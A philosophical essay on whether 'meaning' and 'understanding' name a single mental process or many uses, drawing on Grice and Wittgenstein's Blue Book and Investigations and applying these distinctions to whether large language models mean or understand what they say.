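# Whether "meaning" names one mental process or many uses, and what follows for saying that language models understand

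## The different things "meaning" and "understanding" can be said of

Philosophers disagree about whether the word "meaning" stands for one thing, perhaps something that happens in a speaker's mind, or for a variety of things with no single nature. That disagreement underlies a newer dispute, in artificial intelligence this decade, about whether the words produced by large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) mean anything, and whether these models understand the people who type to them.

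Five ordinary sentences give an idea of the variety:

- "Buch" means book.
- I meant him, not you.
- She said it and meant it.
- Those clouds mean rain.
- I meant to call.

The sentence about "Buch" states what a German word means, and it stays true whoever is speaking and even when nobody is. "I meant him" is about whom one person meant on one occasion; someone else who called out the same words across the same room might have meant you. "She said it and meant it" is about whether she was serious when she said, for example, "I'll resign", not about what her words meant. The example of the clouds involves no speaker. "I meant to call" is about an intention, usually one that wasn't carried out, and involves no word or sign whose meaning is in question.

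The English philosopher Paul Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, gave tests for sorting such sentences. He compared spots that mean measles with three rings on a bus bell that mean the bus is full. Nobody can sensibly say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles". The rings, however, can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor made a mistake and it is half empty. One can also infer from the rings that somebody meant something by them, and one can put their meaning in quotation marks (the rings mean "the bus is full"). Neither works for the spots. Grice called the measles kind of meaning natural and the bell kind nonnatural. The clouds' meaning is natural too, because if the day stays dry, they didn't mean rain after all.

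Grice also put "I meant to call" on the natural side, "for convenience", which looks a little forced. His measles test concerns "means that", so strictly it doesn't apply to "means to". But people mostly say "I meant to call" when they didn't call, which makes it more like the bell than the spots. Grice admitted that some uses would not fit neatly into either group.

Where language is involved, philosophers also distinguish word meaning from speaker's meaning. *Word meaning* is what an expression means in a shared language, whoever uses it, and *speaker's meaning* is what a particular person means by saying something on an occasion. The two usually coincide, but they differ in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, the sentence "He has not been convicted of a crime yet". The words mean that the man has no conviction so far, even when his mother says them.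 A gossip who says them with a raised eyebrow means much more than that. Grice has a simpler case, a man at a fire who calls for a "pump". The word could equally refer to a bicycle pump, but his hearers can tell from his obvious purpose that he doesn't want one.

Neither a mental act nor an intention works as a core shared by all five sentences. A mental act that accompanies the words would suit "I meant him" and perhaps "meant it". It suits "Buch" badly, because "Buch" still means book when every speaker of German is asleep, and it doesn't suit the clouds at all. An intention covers the unmade phone call and the gossip, but it needs a longer explanation for "Buch" and also leaves out the clouds. English uses one verb for all five, which is weak evidence either way. German speakers use *bedeuten* for the word and the clouds, *meinen* for the person they had in mind, and usually a third verb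 for the call.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Blue Book* of 1933–34 starts from the question "What is the meaning of a word?" and comes to treat "meaning" as a word with various uses. In the *Brown Book*, he remarks that even within language, we think of the meaning of signs sometimes as a state of mind of the person using them and sometimes as their role in a system of language. Grice hoped to explain what words mean through what speakers intend.

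### Processes, states, dispositions and abilities

Anyone who places meaning or understanding in the mind has to say what sort of thing it is, and there are several possible answers.

Boiling an egg is a *process*. It takes time, has earlier and later stages, and can be interrupted halfway. A headache is a *state*. It can last from breakfast to noon, but it is never half finished. The fragility of a wine glass is a *disposition*. The glass would break if someone dropped it, even if no one ever does. Being able to swim is an *ability*, which a swimmer keeps while asleep. Abilities, like dispositions, are idle most of the time, but a swimmer can swim badly or choose not to swim, while a glass can't choose whether to break.

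English grammar gives a rough clue to which verbs name processes. *The Language of Time* summarises the philosopher Zeno Vendler's classification of verbs. Vendler noticed that activities such as running consist of successive phases and go naturally into the continuous form, as in "John is running". "John is knowing" sounds wrong, so linguists class "know" as a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* lists it alongside "run" (an activity), "cross the street" (an accomplishment) and "recognize" (an achievement, which happens at a moment). "Understand" seems to be both a state and an achievement, since "she understands the rules" behaves like "know" and "suddenly she understood" behaves like "recognize". Neither use looks much like the name of a process, and "I am meaning him" sounds as wrong as "John is knowing". But grammar can mislead, and a verb that lacks the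 usual signs of a process might still involve one.

The linguists' category of states is also wide enough to include both having a headache and knowing a telephone number. Wittgenstein thought the difference between these was important. In *Zettel*, a posthumous collection of his remarks, he imagines people timing impressions with a stopwatch, and adds, "The duration of knowledge, ability, understanding, could not be determined in this way." A draft contains a similar challenge to someone who claims to have meant something specific by a remark: when did you mean it, and how long did it take?

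*Wittgenstein on the duration and timing of mental phenomena* (Mole, 2018) considers what the difficulty of answering is supposed to prove, which isn't obvious. Knowledge does have a duration. In Mole's example, Smith knew Jones's telephone number from the time she looked it up until an announcement of the lottery numbers made her forget it. Vagueness alone can't explain the difficulty either, because words for impressions are also vague, and Wittgenstein accepts that impressions can be timed with a stopwatch. One of Mole's suggestions is a comparison with a football match. Nobody can start a stopwatch at the winning goal, because whether a goal is the winning one depends on the rest of the match. Wittgenstein may have thought that knowledge and understanding likewise depend on things outside the moment at which they begin. If he was right, a complete record of what was going on in someone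 at that moment might not settle whether the person understood.

### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next *token*, which may be a word or a fragment of a word. A common tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, divides "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The splits need not match the grammatical parts of a word. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, treated "940" as one token but split "941" into "9" and "41" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*).

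The model then turns each token into a *vector*, a long list of numbers that starts out the same wherever the token occurs. The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*, each of which revises them. The important operation is *attention*, which updates a token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens according to their relevance. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features connected to both sport and animals, and may lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the vector for "it" include information from "class". The patterns of numbers produced during this process are the model's *internal states*. They change with every text, while the weights stay fixed in ordinary use after training.

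Training begins with prediction. Developers run the network over a huge body of text and adjust the weights, a little at a time, so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Formally, the model learns to estimate

$$P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_{i-1}),$$

the probability of the token in position *i* given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", a trained model should give a high probability to "be". To produce text, the system chooses a likely next token, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again on the longer text.

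The model produced by this stage continues text well but follows instructions badly. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage called *post-training*, on examples of good conversations and then on people's judgements about which of several responses is better. For "reasoning" models, they add training on mathematics or programming problems, in which the model generates a long stretch of working before its answer. Many current models also handle images and sound, which the system likewise converts into tokens. Developers often build a model into an *agent*, a larger program in which some of the model's output triggers a web search or runs code, and the results come back to the model as further input.

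Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model cannot mean or understand anything because it merely predicts tokens. The inference overlooks post-training, and it mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann make a similar point with evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territories and form friendships. Both replies seem right, but they only remove a quick argument against understanding. They don't show that models understand, because evolution also shaped many things, such as moss, that understand nothing.

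The earlier distinctions apply fairly easily to a model. Computing the next token is a process that an engineer can time. A pattern of activation is a state. A tendency to answer in French when someone writes in French is a disposition. The model keeps its abilities while the computer is idle, because the weights are still there. So someone who looks for understanding in the activations during one reply may be looking for something different from someone who tests what the model can do across a thousand replies, even though both call it understanding.

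### Three questions about one reply

Arguments about language models tend to conflate what the output means, whether the internal states have *content* (are about something, and so can be right or wrong), and whether the system understands.

Suppose a walker in Austria comes to a tap with a sign reading "Kein Trinkwasser". She types the words into a chatbot and asks whether she can fill her bottle. The reply is "No, the sign means that the water isn't for drinking."

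Any reader of English can say what the words of the reply mean, and the walker doesn't need a theory of meaning to see that she shouldn't drink. The sign on the tap is only painted metal, yet its words mean that the water isn't for drinking. This is a precedent for saying that a model's words have word meaning too, which some philosophers deny. Speaker's meaning is harder to settle, because somebody at the waterworks presumably meant the sign as a warning, but it is much less clear whether anybody, or anything, meant the reply as a warning to her.

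Whether the model's internal states have content depends on what happened between her typing and the reply. Perhaps some pattern of activation regularly appears when a text concerns unsafe water. That alone would give the pattern only the kind of meaning clouds have when they mean rain. Grice's measles test shows why this isn't enough for content. A state with content must be able to misrepresent things, and clouds that bring no rain don't misrepresent anything. Millière and Buckner find that philosophical theories of representation have largely converged on two conditions, that the state carries information about a thing and that the system uses this information. They add that there must also be a standard of correctness, typically set by the state's function. The process that produced the reply to the walker may have met none of these conditions. Even if the model had memorised a stock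 sentence about "Kein Trinkwasser", the words on the screen would mean what they mean now.

Suppose she then asks whether she may rinse her boots under the tap, and the chatbot replies that undrinkable water must never touch footwear. The first answer she got still means what it did, yet most people would now hesitate to say that the chatbot had understood the sign. They would disagree about what more it would need to do to count as understanding. Keller and Eisenmann note that "understanding" has no agreed definition, and they report a distinction by Huili Chen and colleagues between accounts on which reliably good performance is enough and accounts that also require suitable internal representations. A chatbot that dealt sensibly with the boots, the dog and a pan of pasta would do well on the first kind of account, but on the second, someone would still have to check whether its internal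 representations were suitable.

The answers can differ in other ways too. A patient waking from an anaesthetic may understand the nurse's question but produce only a mumble that means nothing in any language. A model might have an internal state that represents the subject of a sentence as plural, use it to choose "are" over "is", and sometimes get it wrong. That state would have content of a modest kind, but hardly anyone would conclude from this that the model understood the sentence.

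## The Blue Book, 1933–34: the case against a single process of meaning

Wittgenstein dictated the *Blue Book* to pupils at Cambridge so that they would have something to take home from his lectures. Two years later, he sent out a copy with a covering letter warning that it was very difficult to understand, because he had only hinted at so many points and had meant the notes for people who heard the lectures. The warning is fair, since his case against a mental process of meaning runs over some sixty pages, with digressions on toothache and water divining. He never lists its premises, though the steps fit together fairly well.

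Wittgenstein begins by replacing the question "What is the meaning of a word?" with a more modest one, what an explanation of a word's meaning looks like. Asking how we measure length helps clarify what length is, and he hopes that asking about explanations will help clarify meaning in the same way. Some explanations use other words. Others use pointing, which seems to get outside language. But if a teacher points to a pencil and says "this is tove", the pupil may think that "tove" means pencil, round, wood, one, or hard. It then seems that the pupil must interpret the gesture, and that he does so in his mind.

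Suppose the teacher points to an instrument the pupil doesn't know and says "This is a banjo". The word "guitar" may come into the pupil's mind, or an image, or nothing at all. Later the teacher tells him to pick out a banjo from a pile. If he picks a banjo, we say that he interpreted the word correctly. If he picks some other instrument, we may say that he took "banjo" to mean any string instrument. We judge his interpretation by what he picks, but Wittgenstein remarks that we are inclined to assume a definite act of interpreting besides the act of picking.

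### Images and arrows

The assumption is very tempting because a written sentence is only ink, and ink by itself seems dead. The German logician Gottlob Frege had ridiculed the formalists in mathematics for confusing the sign with its meaning, as if mathematics dealt with dashes on paper. Wittgenstein extends Frege's thought to sentences in general. Adding more dashes won't bring a dead sentence to life, so it seems that something immaterial must accompany the sentence and do so. The mind seems a good place to locate it, since a person can think about a man who is thousands of miles away, or dead, and no ordinary machinery seems able to do that.

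Wittgenstein imagines ordering a man to fetch a red flower from a meadow, and asks how the man knows what to bring when he has only heard a word. One possible answer is that "red" calls up a red image in his mind, which he compares with flowers until one matches. Wittgenstein agrees that people could search this way, but he suggests replacing the image with a physical object. The man could carry a chart that pairs colour names with coloured squares, find the square for "red", and look for a flower of that colour. The chart would do everything the image was supposed to do, and a painter might need one for "Prussian blue". But nobody thinks that a square of red paper gives life to a word, so it is hard to see why a mental image of the same colour should. Wittgenstein says that once the image is replaced in this way and "loses its occult character", it no longer seems to give the sentence any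 life.

Wittgenstein has a shorter argument to the same effect, based on the order "imagine a red patch". If understanding the word "red" required imagining something red, a person would have to imagine a red patch before he could obey, as a pattern for the one he was about to imagine, and few people are tempted to believe this.

A defender of images can reply that the image gives life to the word because, unlike the paper, it is mental. The argument doesn't refute this reply, but it makes the reply look empty, because the image was recommended for its likeness to a red flower, and the paper has that too. The defender still has to explain what being mental adds. Schroeder (2018), in *Wittgenstein and His Legacy*, explains Wittgenstein's later objections to images with a more direct counterexample. The word "winter" may make someone picture an old aunt pouring out tea without his thinking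 that "winter" means that. Two people may also have different images on hearing a word while agreeing perfectly about its meaning.

Wittgenstein suggests that if we had to name the life of the sign, we should say that it was its use. He thinks people look for the use as if it were an object that exists alongside the sign. Later in the book, he gives the example of a chess player who puts a paper crown on the white king and says that the crown means something to him in the game, which he can't express in rules. Wittgenstein replies that as long as the king moves as before, the crown doesn't have what he calls a meaning, whatever the player feels when he looks at it.

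An intention is a more promising candidate for the inner accompaniment than an image. Likeness doesn't make a portrait a portrait of Mr N, since a bad portrait of him is still a portrait of him. Wittgenstein accepts that the painter's intention does, and then asks what happens when someone intends this. Perhaps someone told the painter to paint N, and he sat down in front of N and did the things we call copying a face. Trying to copy also takes different forms, which answers the objection that copying already involves the intention to copy. Someone trying to copy an ellipse may look at it, draw, measure, and curse when the drawing doesn't match, or he may just say "I am going to copy this ellipse" and draw one like it. Wittgenstein finds a great many combinations of actions and states of mind here, and no additional element that turns them into intending.

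Wittgenstein uses an example with arrows to argue against the idea that something behind our actions fixes what they are directed at. Someone orders a man to walk in a certain direction by drawing an arrow. The arrow could also mean "walk the opposite way", and two people who wanted to deceive a third might agree to use it like that. So it looks as though the person who draws the arrow must also *mean* it in one direction, and that this meaning settles which way the man should walk. Wittgenstein supposes that we could draw the process of meaning, whatever it is, as a second arrow under the first, pointing the same way or the opposite way. But someone can take the second arrow in more than one way too, and if it needs a third arrow to fix its direction, the third needs a fourth, and so on without end.

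This looks like an infinite regress, but Wittgenstein points out that any actual column has a bottom arrow. To insist that the bottom one could also be interpreted is only to say that one could draw a longer column. A believer in a process of meaning may therefore declare that the meaning is the *last* interpretation, the one that needs no other. He must then say what distinguishes it from the signs above it. He might answer that he imagines the last arrow, whereas the others are drawn. But imagining an arrow makes it no clearer which way to walk than drawing one does, so he has told us only that he won't call any further arrow an interpretation of that one.

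Yet people do follow arrows, and interpreting does come to an end. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, a man receives a telegram in cipher and uses the key to translate it into ordinary language. He then reads the translation, usually without interpreting it further. People sometimes translate one sign into another because they don't understand the original as it stands. If they had to do this every time, they would never understand anything. On Schroeder's reading, the later Wittgenstein held that the translating stops at a skill the reader has acquired by training.

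### Looking for the act itself

In the arrow argument, Wittgenstein supposes that there is a process of meaning and asks what it could achieve. He also asks whether such a process usually occurs. He thinks that when someone says "I should be delighted to see you" and means it, there is hardly ever a conscious process alongside the words that the speaker could put into words of its own. He can imagine exceptions. A man might habitually accompany each English sentence with a silent German one, and we might call the German sentence the meaning of the English. An actor's "aside" on the stage is a real case of something similar. Wittgenstein suspects that we take such cases as typical because "to say something" and "to mean something" have similar grammar, so they seem to stand for two parallel activities.

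A tone of voice and a look on the speaker's face often accompany sincere words, and one could call these the process of meaning the words. But they accompany a sentence as a tune accompanies the words of a song, and a tune doesn't translate the words. A warm tone might show that the speaker really is delighted, but not which of two people called Smith she is delighted to see.

The phrase "I meant him" need not report an inner act, though it sounds like such a report and so seems to be better evidence for one. Suppose someone says that Napoleon was crowned in 1804. A listener asks, "Did you mean the man who won the battle of Austerlitz?" and he answers, "Yes, I meant him." He need not have had Austerlitz in mind when he spoke about the coronation, although the past tense suggests that he did. In another example, a friend says that Mr N will come this afternoon, someone points to a man in the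 room and asks, "Do you mean him?", and the friend says yes. Wittgenstein holds that this conversation connects the name with the man, but we are tempted to think that the friend's mind must already have connected them while he was saying the name.

The connection can also come before the act of speaking or thinking. If someone has explained the name "Mr Smith" by pointing to Smith, the connection dates from that explanation, which may have taken place years ago. Wittgenstein denies that anything must make the connection during the act itself. He says the same of a man who imagines King's College on fire. The image might fit a dozen similar buildings equally well, yet the man has no doubt which one he is imagining. Wittgenstein suggests that his saying so is like writing "Portrait of Mr So-and-so" under a picture.

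The comparison is imperfect because the friend, unlike a painter choosing a title, can answer the question about Mr N falsely. He may have had a different Mr N in mind and say yes to avoid embarrassment. His answer then fails to fit something about the earlier moment, so he can't simply be deciding what he meant when he answers. Schroeder's account of the later Wittgenstein offers a way to allow for this without bringing back the inner act. On this account, the difference between meaning one thing and meaning another often lies only in what the speaker would have said or done if someone had asked at the time. If asked then, the embarrassed friend would have pointed to another man, had he been honest.

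Expecting works in a similar way. A gun goes off, and someone says that the crash wasn't as loud as he had expected. He must admit that he hadn't imagined a louder one. While he was waiting, he had opened his mouth, held on to something to steady himself, and perhaps said "This is going to be terrible."

Wittgenstein then invites his pupils to look for the act of meaning directly. He tells them to say "It is hot in this room", mean "It is cold", and observe closely what they are doing. He doesn't report any results. Some people will probably say "cold" under their breath, some will put on an ironic voice, and others will think of shivering, or find that they have only said the sentence and frowned. But if two people have agreed beforehand that "hot" is to mean cold, as in his example of an order to be carried out in reverse, one of them can say "It is hot" and mean that it is cold without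 any effort of concentration.

The experiment is a reply to the objection that people can lie, or say one thing and mean another, so there must apparently be two things going on. Wittgenstein accepts that people do this, but asks us to imagine how many different things happen when they do. He can even imagine beings who do all their private thinking in asides and lie by saying one thing aloud and the opposite in an aside, though human lying seldom works this way.

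To separate saying from meaning, Wittgenstein uses a companion experiment that asks the reader to say "It will probably rain tomorrow" and mean it, then to think the same thought and mean the same thing again without saying anything, aloud or silently. If meaning accompanied the words as a tune does, one could leave out the words and keep the meaning, just as one can hum a song. I suspect Wittgenstein assumed that most people would not know how to follow the second instruction.

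People can speak without thinking. Someone might do this on purpose by reading a sentence aloud while pinching his skin hard, so that the words call up none of their usual images and feelings. But Wittgenstein doubts that the difference between ordinary thoughtless speech and meaning what one says always lies in what happens during the speaking. It may lie in what happens before or after. Suppose two drivers read "Bridge closed" aloud from a sign in the same flat voice. One turns round, while the other drives on to the barrier and says he hadn't taken in what he was reading. A recording of their voices wouldn't show which driver was which, and perhaps a record of their passing images and feelings wouldn't either.

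### One word for many processes

If no single act turns up, it is natural to suspect that the search wasn't thorough enough. Wittgenstein's answer is to look at words for which nobody feels that a single act must exist. His best example is estimating a length "by the eye", which he illustrates with four cases:

- A man says that a building has four storeys of about fifteen feet each, so it must be about sixty feet high.
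- Another roughly knows what a yard looks like at that distance, so the thing must be about four yards long.
- Another can imagine a tall man reaching to about a certain point, so the point must be about six feet above the ground.
- Another says, "I don't know; it just looks like a yard."

The man with the building does a small multiplication. The man who pictures a tall figure uses his imagination, and the one who says "it just looks like a yard" may only look and speak. Wittgenstein expects this last case to puzzle people, who will want to know what *really* happened when the man estimated. He answers that there may have been nothing more. We still call it estimating, and we don't need to find a hidden multiplication to do so.

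Wittgenstein doesn't say directly why we call all four estimating, but his discussion of a water diviner suggests an answer. The diviner claims to feel in his hands that water is three feet under the ground. Wittgenstein says he doesn't yet understand this claim, although he knows what "three feet" and "I feel" mean. The claim wouldn't be puzzling if the diviner had learnt to estimate depth by digging whenever he had a certain feeling and matching the feeling with the measured depth. On this view, a remark is an estimate of length largely because of its connection with measuring, which people learn and can check. The man to whom a thing "just looks like a yard" has learnt that connection, even if nothing passes through his mind when he makes the estimate.

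Expecting a visitor is closer to meaning, because it too seems to be a state of mind. A expects B to come to tea between four and half past. He sees B's name in his diary, prepares tea for two, wonders whether B smokes, puts out cigarettes, and towards half past four begins to feel impatient. Wittgenstein says that the different processes of expecting someone to tea share no single feature, though many features overlap. This claim is open to objection, since one could say that in every case A believes that B will come, or would be surprised if he didn't. But neither of these is a process that goes on from four until half past, so the example still counts against the view Wittgenstein is attacking.

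Wittgenstein had introduced overlapping features a few pages earlier, with games. He compares games to a family, some of whose members have the same nose, others the same eyebrows, and others the same way of walking. This idea of *family resemblance* opposes the assumption that all games must share some property that justifies the word "game". He blames that assumption on a "craving for generality", which he traces to several roots. People think of a property as an ingredient, as though beauty were in beautiful things as alcohol is in beer and wine. They suppose that someone who understands the word "leaf" carries a general picture of a leaf. They confuse a state of consciousness, such as toothache, with a state of some hypothetical mental mechanism. They admire science, which explains many phenomena by a few laws, and expect philosophy to do the same. He does not object to anyone giving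 a word such as "wishing" a sharp definition, but says its boundary will never entirely coincide with the way people use the word.

The remark about odd jobs comes much later, just after Wittgenstein sums up his discussion of thinking and meaning. "Meaning", he says, is "one of the words of which one may say that they have odd jobs". He compares language to an institution where most members have regular functions that its statutes could easily describe, but some do odd jobs, which may still be extremely important. Philosophers get into trouble, he says, when they describe an important odd-job word as if it had a regular function.

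Wittgenstein doesn't connect the odd-job comparison with the family of games, and the two ideas are not quite the same. Family resemblance concerns the things a word covers, such as chess, patience and football, which are alike in various ways even though "game" may serve much the same purpose each time. The odd-job comparison concerns the different purposes one word can serve. We might say "'Buch' means book" to teach someone a word, "I meant him, not you" to clear up a misunderstanding, and "she meant it" to warn people to take her seriously. If these uses overlap, then "meaning" is a family too, but they needn't resemble one another much, just as an odd-job man's tasks needn't.

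Elsewhere in the Blue Book, Wittgenstein distinguishes words with several clearly defined meanings, which are easy to put in a table, from words that people use "in a thousand different ways which gradually merge into one another". The word "meaning" is more like the second kind. A lexicographer can separate the bank of a river from the bank that lends money, but would have more trouble deciding where meaning a remark seriously shades into meaning a particular thing by it.

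The odd-job passage is weak as an argument because it only draws a comparison, and its support comes from the examples before it. Those examples count against a single *process* of meaning, but they leave room for a single account of another sort. Wittgenstein sometimes seems to offer one, as when he says flatly that the use of a word in practice is its meaning. If all meaning is use, the word "meaning" may have a regular function after all. In *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Blue Book*, Hauptli (2014) asks his students whether the remark about the life of the sign is a thesis, a kind of therapy, or both. The therapeutic reading has some support, because Wittgenstein says only that use is what we should name *if* we had to name something. He also compares words to a hammer, a chisel, a square, a glue pot and glue. People use all of these things, but saying so doesn't explain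 how to use any one of them.

Wittgenstein, however, had connected meaning with use long before the *Blue Book*. De Queiroz (2025), in *Meaning as Use, Application, Employment, Purpose, Usefulness*, traces the connection through his manuscripts from a notebook entry of October 1914, which says that to recognise the sign in the sign one must attend to its use. In a manuscript of 1929–30, Wittgenstein tries out the formula "its meaning is its purpose". Because he returned to the idea for so long, he probably wanted it to do more than clear up a confusion, though the *Blue Book* doesn't settle how much more.

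### Unconscious processes

Wittgenstein grants that peculiar acts of consciousness may accompany the expression of our thoughts, but he no longer says that they must. He also accepts that psychologists might build a model of the mind to explain what people do, as physicists once built mechanical models of the ether to explain electricity. The model might have to be very complicated, and natural science would have to decide whether it was right. He complains that philosophers mistake a puzzle about words for a gap in this kind of scientific knowledge.

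Wittgenstein illustrates the difference with a string of beads. Someone who sees beads coming out of a box through a hole in the lid will say that they must all have been in the box before. This is a hypothesis, because he would have seen the same thing if each bead had come into existence at the hole. Similarly, when a man who knows a tune by heart produces one note after another, it seems that the whole tune must have been stored in him beforehand, like a gramophone record. Something may have been stored, but he hasn't observed it, and he is mistaken if he treats it as a conscious event that he remembers.

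This distinction matters for the most obvious objection to Wittgenstein's argument, that it relies on introspection. English speakers make verbs agree with their subjects without noticing how they do it. Meaning something may likewise be an unconscious process, and it may be the same one every time. The man who said "Napoleon" would then have meant the victor of Austerlitz through some process in his brain, even though he noticed nothing. That process could also explain why he would have given the same answer if asked at once.

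Part of the case is vulnerable to this. "Observe closely what you are doing" is an instruction to introspect, and a person who does so and finds nothing has learnt little about his brain. When Wittgenstein discusses how anyone can think what is not the case, he does say that the difficulty comes from a misleading form of expression and isn't one of introspection. This explains his purpose, but it doesn't rule out the process.

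Wittgenstein comes nearer to an answer when he discusses "unconscious toothache". Suppose people find it practical to use this name for a certain kind of tooth decay that doesn't hurt. They can then say that a man has toothache and doesn't know it. Wittgenstein sees nothing wrong with this, provided they remember that they are using "know" in a new way and can say what counts as finding out. Someone who speaks of an unconscious act of meaning Mr N needs to give a similar explanation. At present, we normally find out whom a speaker meant by asking him. If a brain process indicated a different man from the one he sincerely named, we would have to decide which to rely on, and it isn't obvious that we should choose the brain process.

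The better reply is that the arrow argument doesn't depend on consciousness, since an unconscious arrow can point the wrong way as easily as an imagined one. Raleigh develops this reply in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, using a passage from the early 1930s in which Wittgenstein discusses a pianola, a piano that plays from a roll of punched paper. The meaning of the holes can't simply be their effect on the keys and hammers, because a pianola in bad condition produces hisses and bangs, and nobody would call those the meaning. One could say instead that the meaning is the effect on a pianola in good condition. But the natural way to define good condition is that the machine plays the notes the holes stand for, and this definition takes the meaning of the holes for granted.

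Raleigh concludes that even a complete causal account of how people answer a question couldn't, by itself, separate correct answers from incorrect ones. This seems right, and it applies to brains as well as pianolas, including the brain of the man Wittgenstein imagines watching his own brain in a mirror while he thinks. But it doesn't rule out scientists discovering that the same process occurs whenever people mean what they say.

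Wittgenstein distinguishes a *criterion*, which is part of what we mean by calling something angina, from a *symptom*, which experience has taught us goes with it. If doctors define angina by a particular bacillus, the bacillus is the criterion and an inflamed throat is a symptom. But doctors often use the name of a disease without having decided which is which, and they may easily come to define it by something that was once only a symptom. People might do the same with "meaning it" if neuroscientists found a process that reliably accompanied it. Wittgenstein would presumably call that a new definition, while the scientists might say they had discovered what meaning was all along. Even so, the process would need a standard by which it could go wrong, and the *Blue Book* doesn't discuss whether its biological function could supply one.

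## The Investigations and Kripke: understanding, rules and inner states

Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, is more cautious about use than he had been in the *Blue Book*. In section 43, he says that in a large class of cases, "though not for all", we can define a word's "meaning" as its use in the language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein*, he prepared the final manuscript in 1945 but withdrew it from publication at the last minute. It came out two years after his death.

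In this sentence, Wittgenstein explains only some uses of the word "meaning", though people often quote just the end, as if it defined meaning itself. He doesn't say which uses he is leaving out. An obvious candidate is the sense in which clouds mean rain, because nobody uses clouds to say anything. "I meant him, not you" probably isn't one, because he was writing about the German noun *Bedeutung*, which doesn't cover it. His translator, Elizabeth Anscombe, used "defined" for the verb *erklären*, which usually means "explain".

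Even where the formula applies, it explains little until someone describes the use. In the book's first example, a shopkeeper receives a slip marked "five red apples". He opens the drawer marked "apples", looks up "red" on a chart of colours, and says the numbers up to five, taking an apple for each. The three words are used in quite different ways. Wittgenstein uses the term *language-game* for words together with the actions that belong to them, and he invents many simple ones to make such differences easy to see. Saying that every word has a use is rather like saying that every tool modifies something. One can insist that a ruler modifies our knowledge of a thing's length, but Wittgenstein asks what we would gain by it.

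Wittgenstein holds only that its use gives a sentence its particular sense, not that a sentence is true if it is useful. De Queiroz quotes a 1946 manuscript in which Wittgenstein imagines someone asking whether he is a pragmatist and answers, for this reason, that he isn't.

The formula excludes the idea that a name's meaning is the thing it stands for. When Mr N. N. dies, his name keeps its meaning, or nobody could say that Mr N. N. is dead. But the formula seems to conflict with the way we understand a word like "cube" as soon as we hear it, since the word's use is spread over years. A picture of a cube may come to mind, but Wittgenstein argues that it doesn't settle the use in advance, because one can easily imagine a method of projection by which the same picture fits a triangular prism. He then examines what happens when a person suddenly understands.

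### "Now I can go on"

Wittgenstein imagines a teacher trying to get a pupil to write out the numbers from 0 to 9. If the pupil writes figures at random, the lesson can't continue. If he writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, he seems to have misunderstood systematically, though no sharp line separates random mistakes from systematic ones. Suppose the teacher eventually succeeds, and the pupil reaches 100 without help. Wittgenstein says we can't state how far he must go before he has mastered the system. We may then want to say that the writing only applies his understanding, and that the understanding itself is a state that produces the correct writing.

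In another example, A writes down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B tries to find the law of the series. At some point B knows how to go on. Various things may have happened in him:

- He was trying out formulas. After A had written 19, he tried $a_n = n^2 + n - 1$, and the 29 confirmed it.
- He watched with a feeling of tension and all sorts of vague thoughts, then asked himself what the differences were and found 4, 6, 8, 10.
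- He said "Yes, I know that series" and continued it, as he would have continued 1, 3, 5, 7, 9.
- He said nothing and simply wrote the next number, perhaps with a quick intake of breath and the feeling "that's easy!"

The *Brown Book* (Ludwig Wittgenstein Project edition) contains a similar list for a man who fetches cloth of a certain colour from memory. He may compare each bolt with a mental image, shake his head until a tension relaxes at the fifth bolt, or just take the fifth bolt down.

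None of the things on B's list is the understanding. B could have understood without any particular one of them, since another might have happened instead. Thinking of the formula isn't enough for understanding either. A man who knew no algebra might remember "n² + n − 1" from a blackboard just as A wrote 29, and still not know what to write next.

One may suspect that the real process lies hidden behind all these. Wittgenstein asks why, even if we found something that happened in every case, it should be the understanding. He also asks how we would know what to look for if the process is hidden. This second question is less damaging than it sounds. Doctors can look for the hidden cause of a fever before they know what it is, because they can already tell who has a fever. Likewise, anyone looking for a process common to all who understand needs a way of telling who understands that doesn't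 depend on having found the process.

When the formula occurs to B, the circumstances justify him in saying "Now I can go on", such as his having learnt algebra and used such formulas before. Wittgenstein compares B's words with a signal, not a shortened description of these circumstances, and says that we judge whether B gave it correctly by what he goes on to do. Continuing the series is a *criterion* of understanding, in the sense that the *Blue Book* explains with angina, while a quick breath is at best a symptom. But a criterion isn't a guarantee. If B says that he can go on and then gets stuck, Wittgenstein thinks that what we say will depend on the case. Perhaps B could have gone on when he said so, if a knock at the door distracted him, but he was probably wrong if he had only felt a surge of confidence.

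Wittgenstein advises, "Try not to think of understanding as a 'mental process' at all." He doesn't deny that there are mental processes, such as a pain growing worse, or that some of them are characteristic of understanding. He also considers the idea that knowing the alphabet is a state of some apparatus, perhaps the brain, and that this state explains what a person does. He objects that there should be two criteria for such a state, one of which would be knowledge of how the apparatus is built, apart from what it does. Nobody had that knowledge in 1945. Someone who acquired it would be more justified in speaking of such a state, but would first have had to identify it through what people who know the alphabet can do.

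### Reading machines and thinking machines

Reading seems more likely to involve a distinct inner process, especially if we set aside understanding what is read, as Wittgenstein does. He uses "reading" to cover turning print into speech, writing from dictation, playing from a score and similar activities. A practised reader can do this while thinking about something else. A beginner spells out some words, guesses others, and may know part of the page by heart, so his teacher says he isn't really reading. Yet the same thing may be passing through both readers' minds when they say a particular word.

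Sensations don't reliably separate reading from pretending to read. A man who has learnt a Russian sentence by heart, and recites it while looking at the page, will feel that he is cheating. But Wittgenstein imagines a drug that makes a fluent reader feel as if he were reciting from memory while reading out a text he has never seen. Most people would presumably say that he is reading, whatever he feels.

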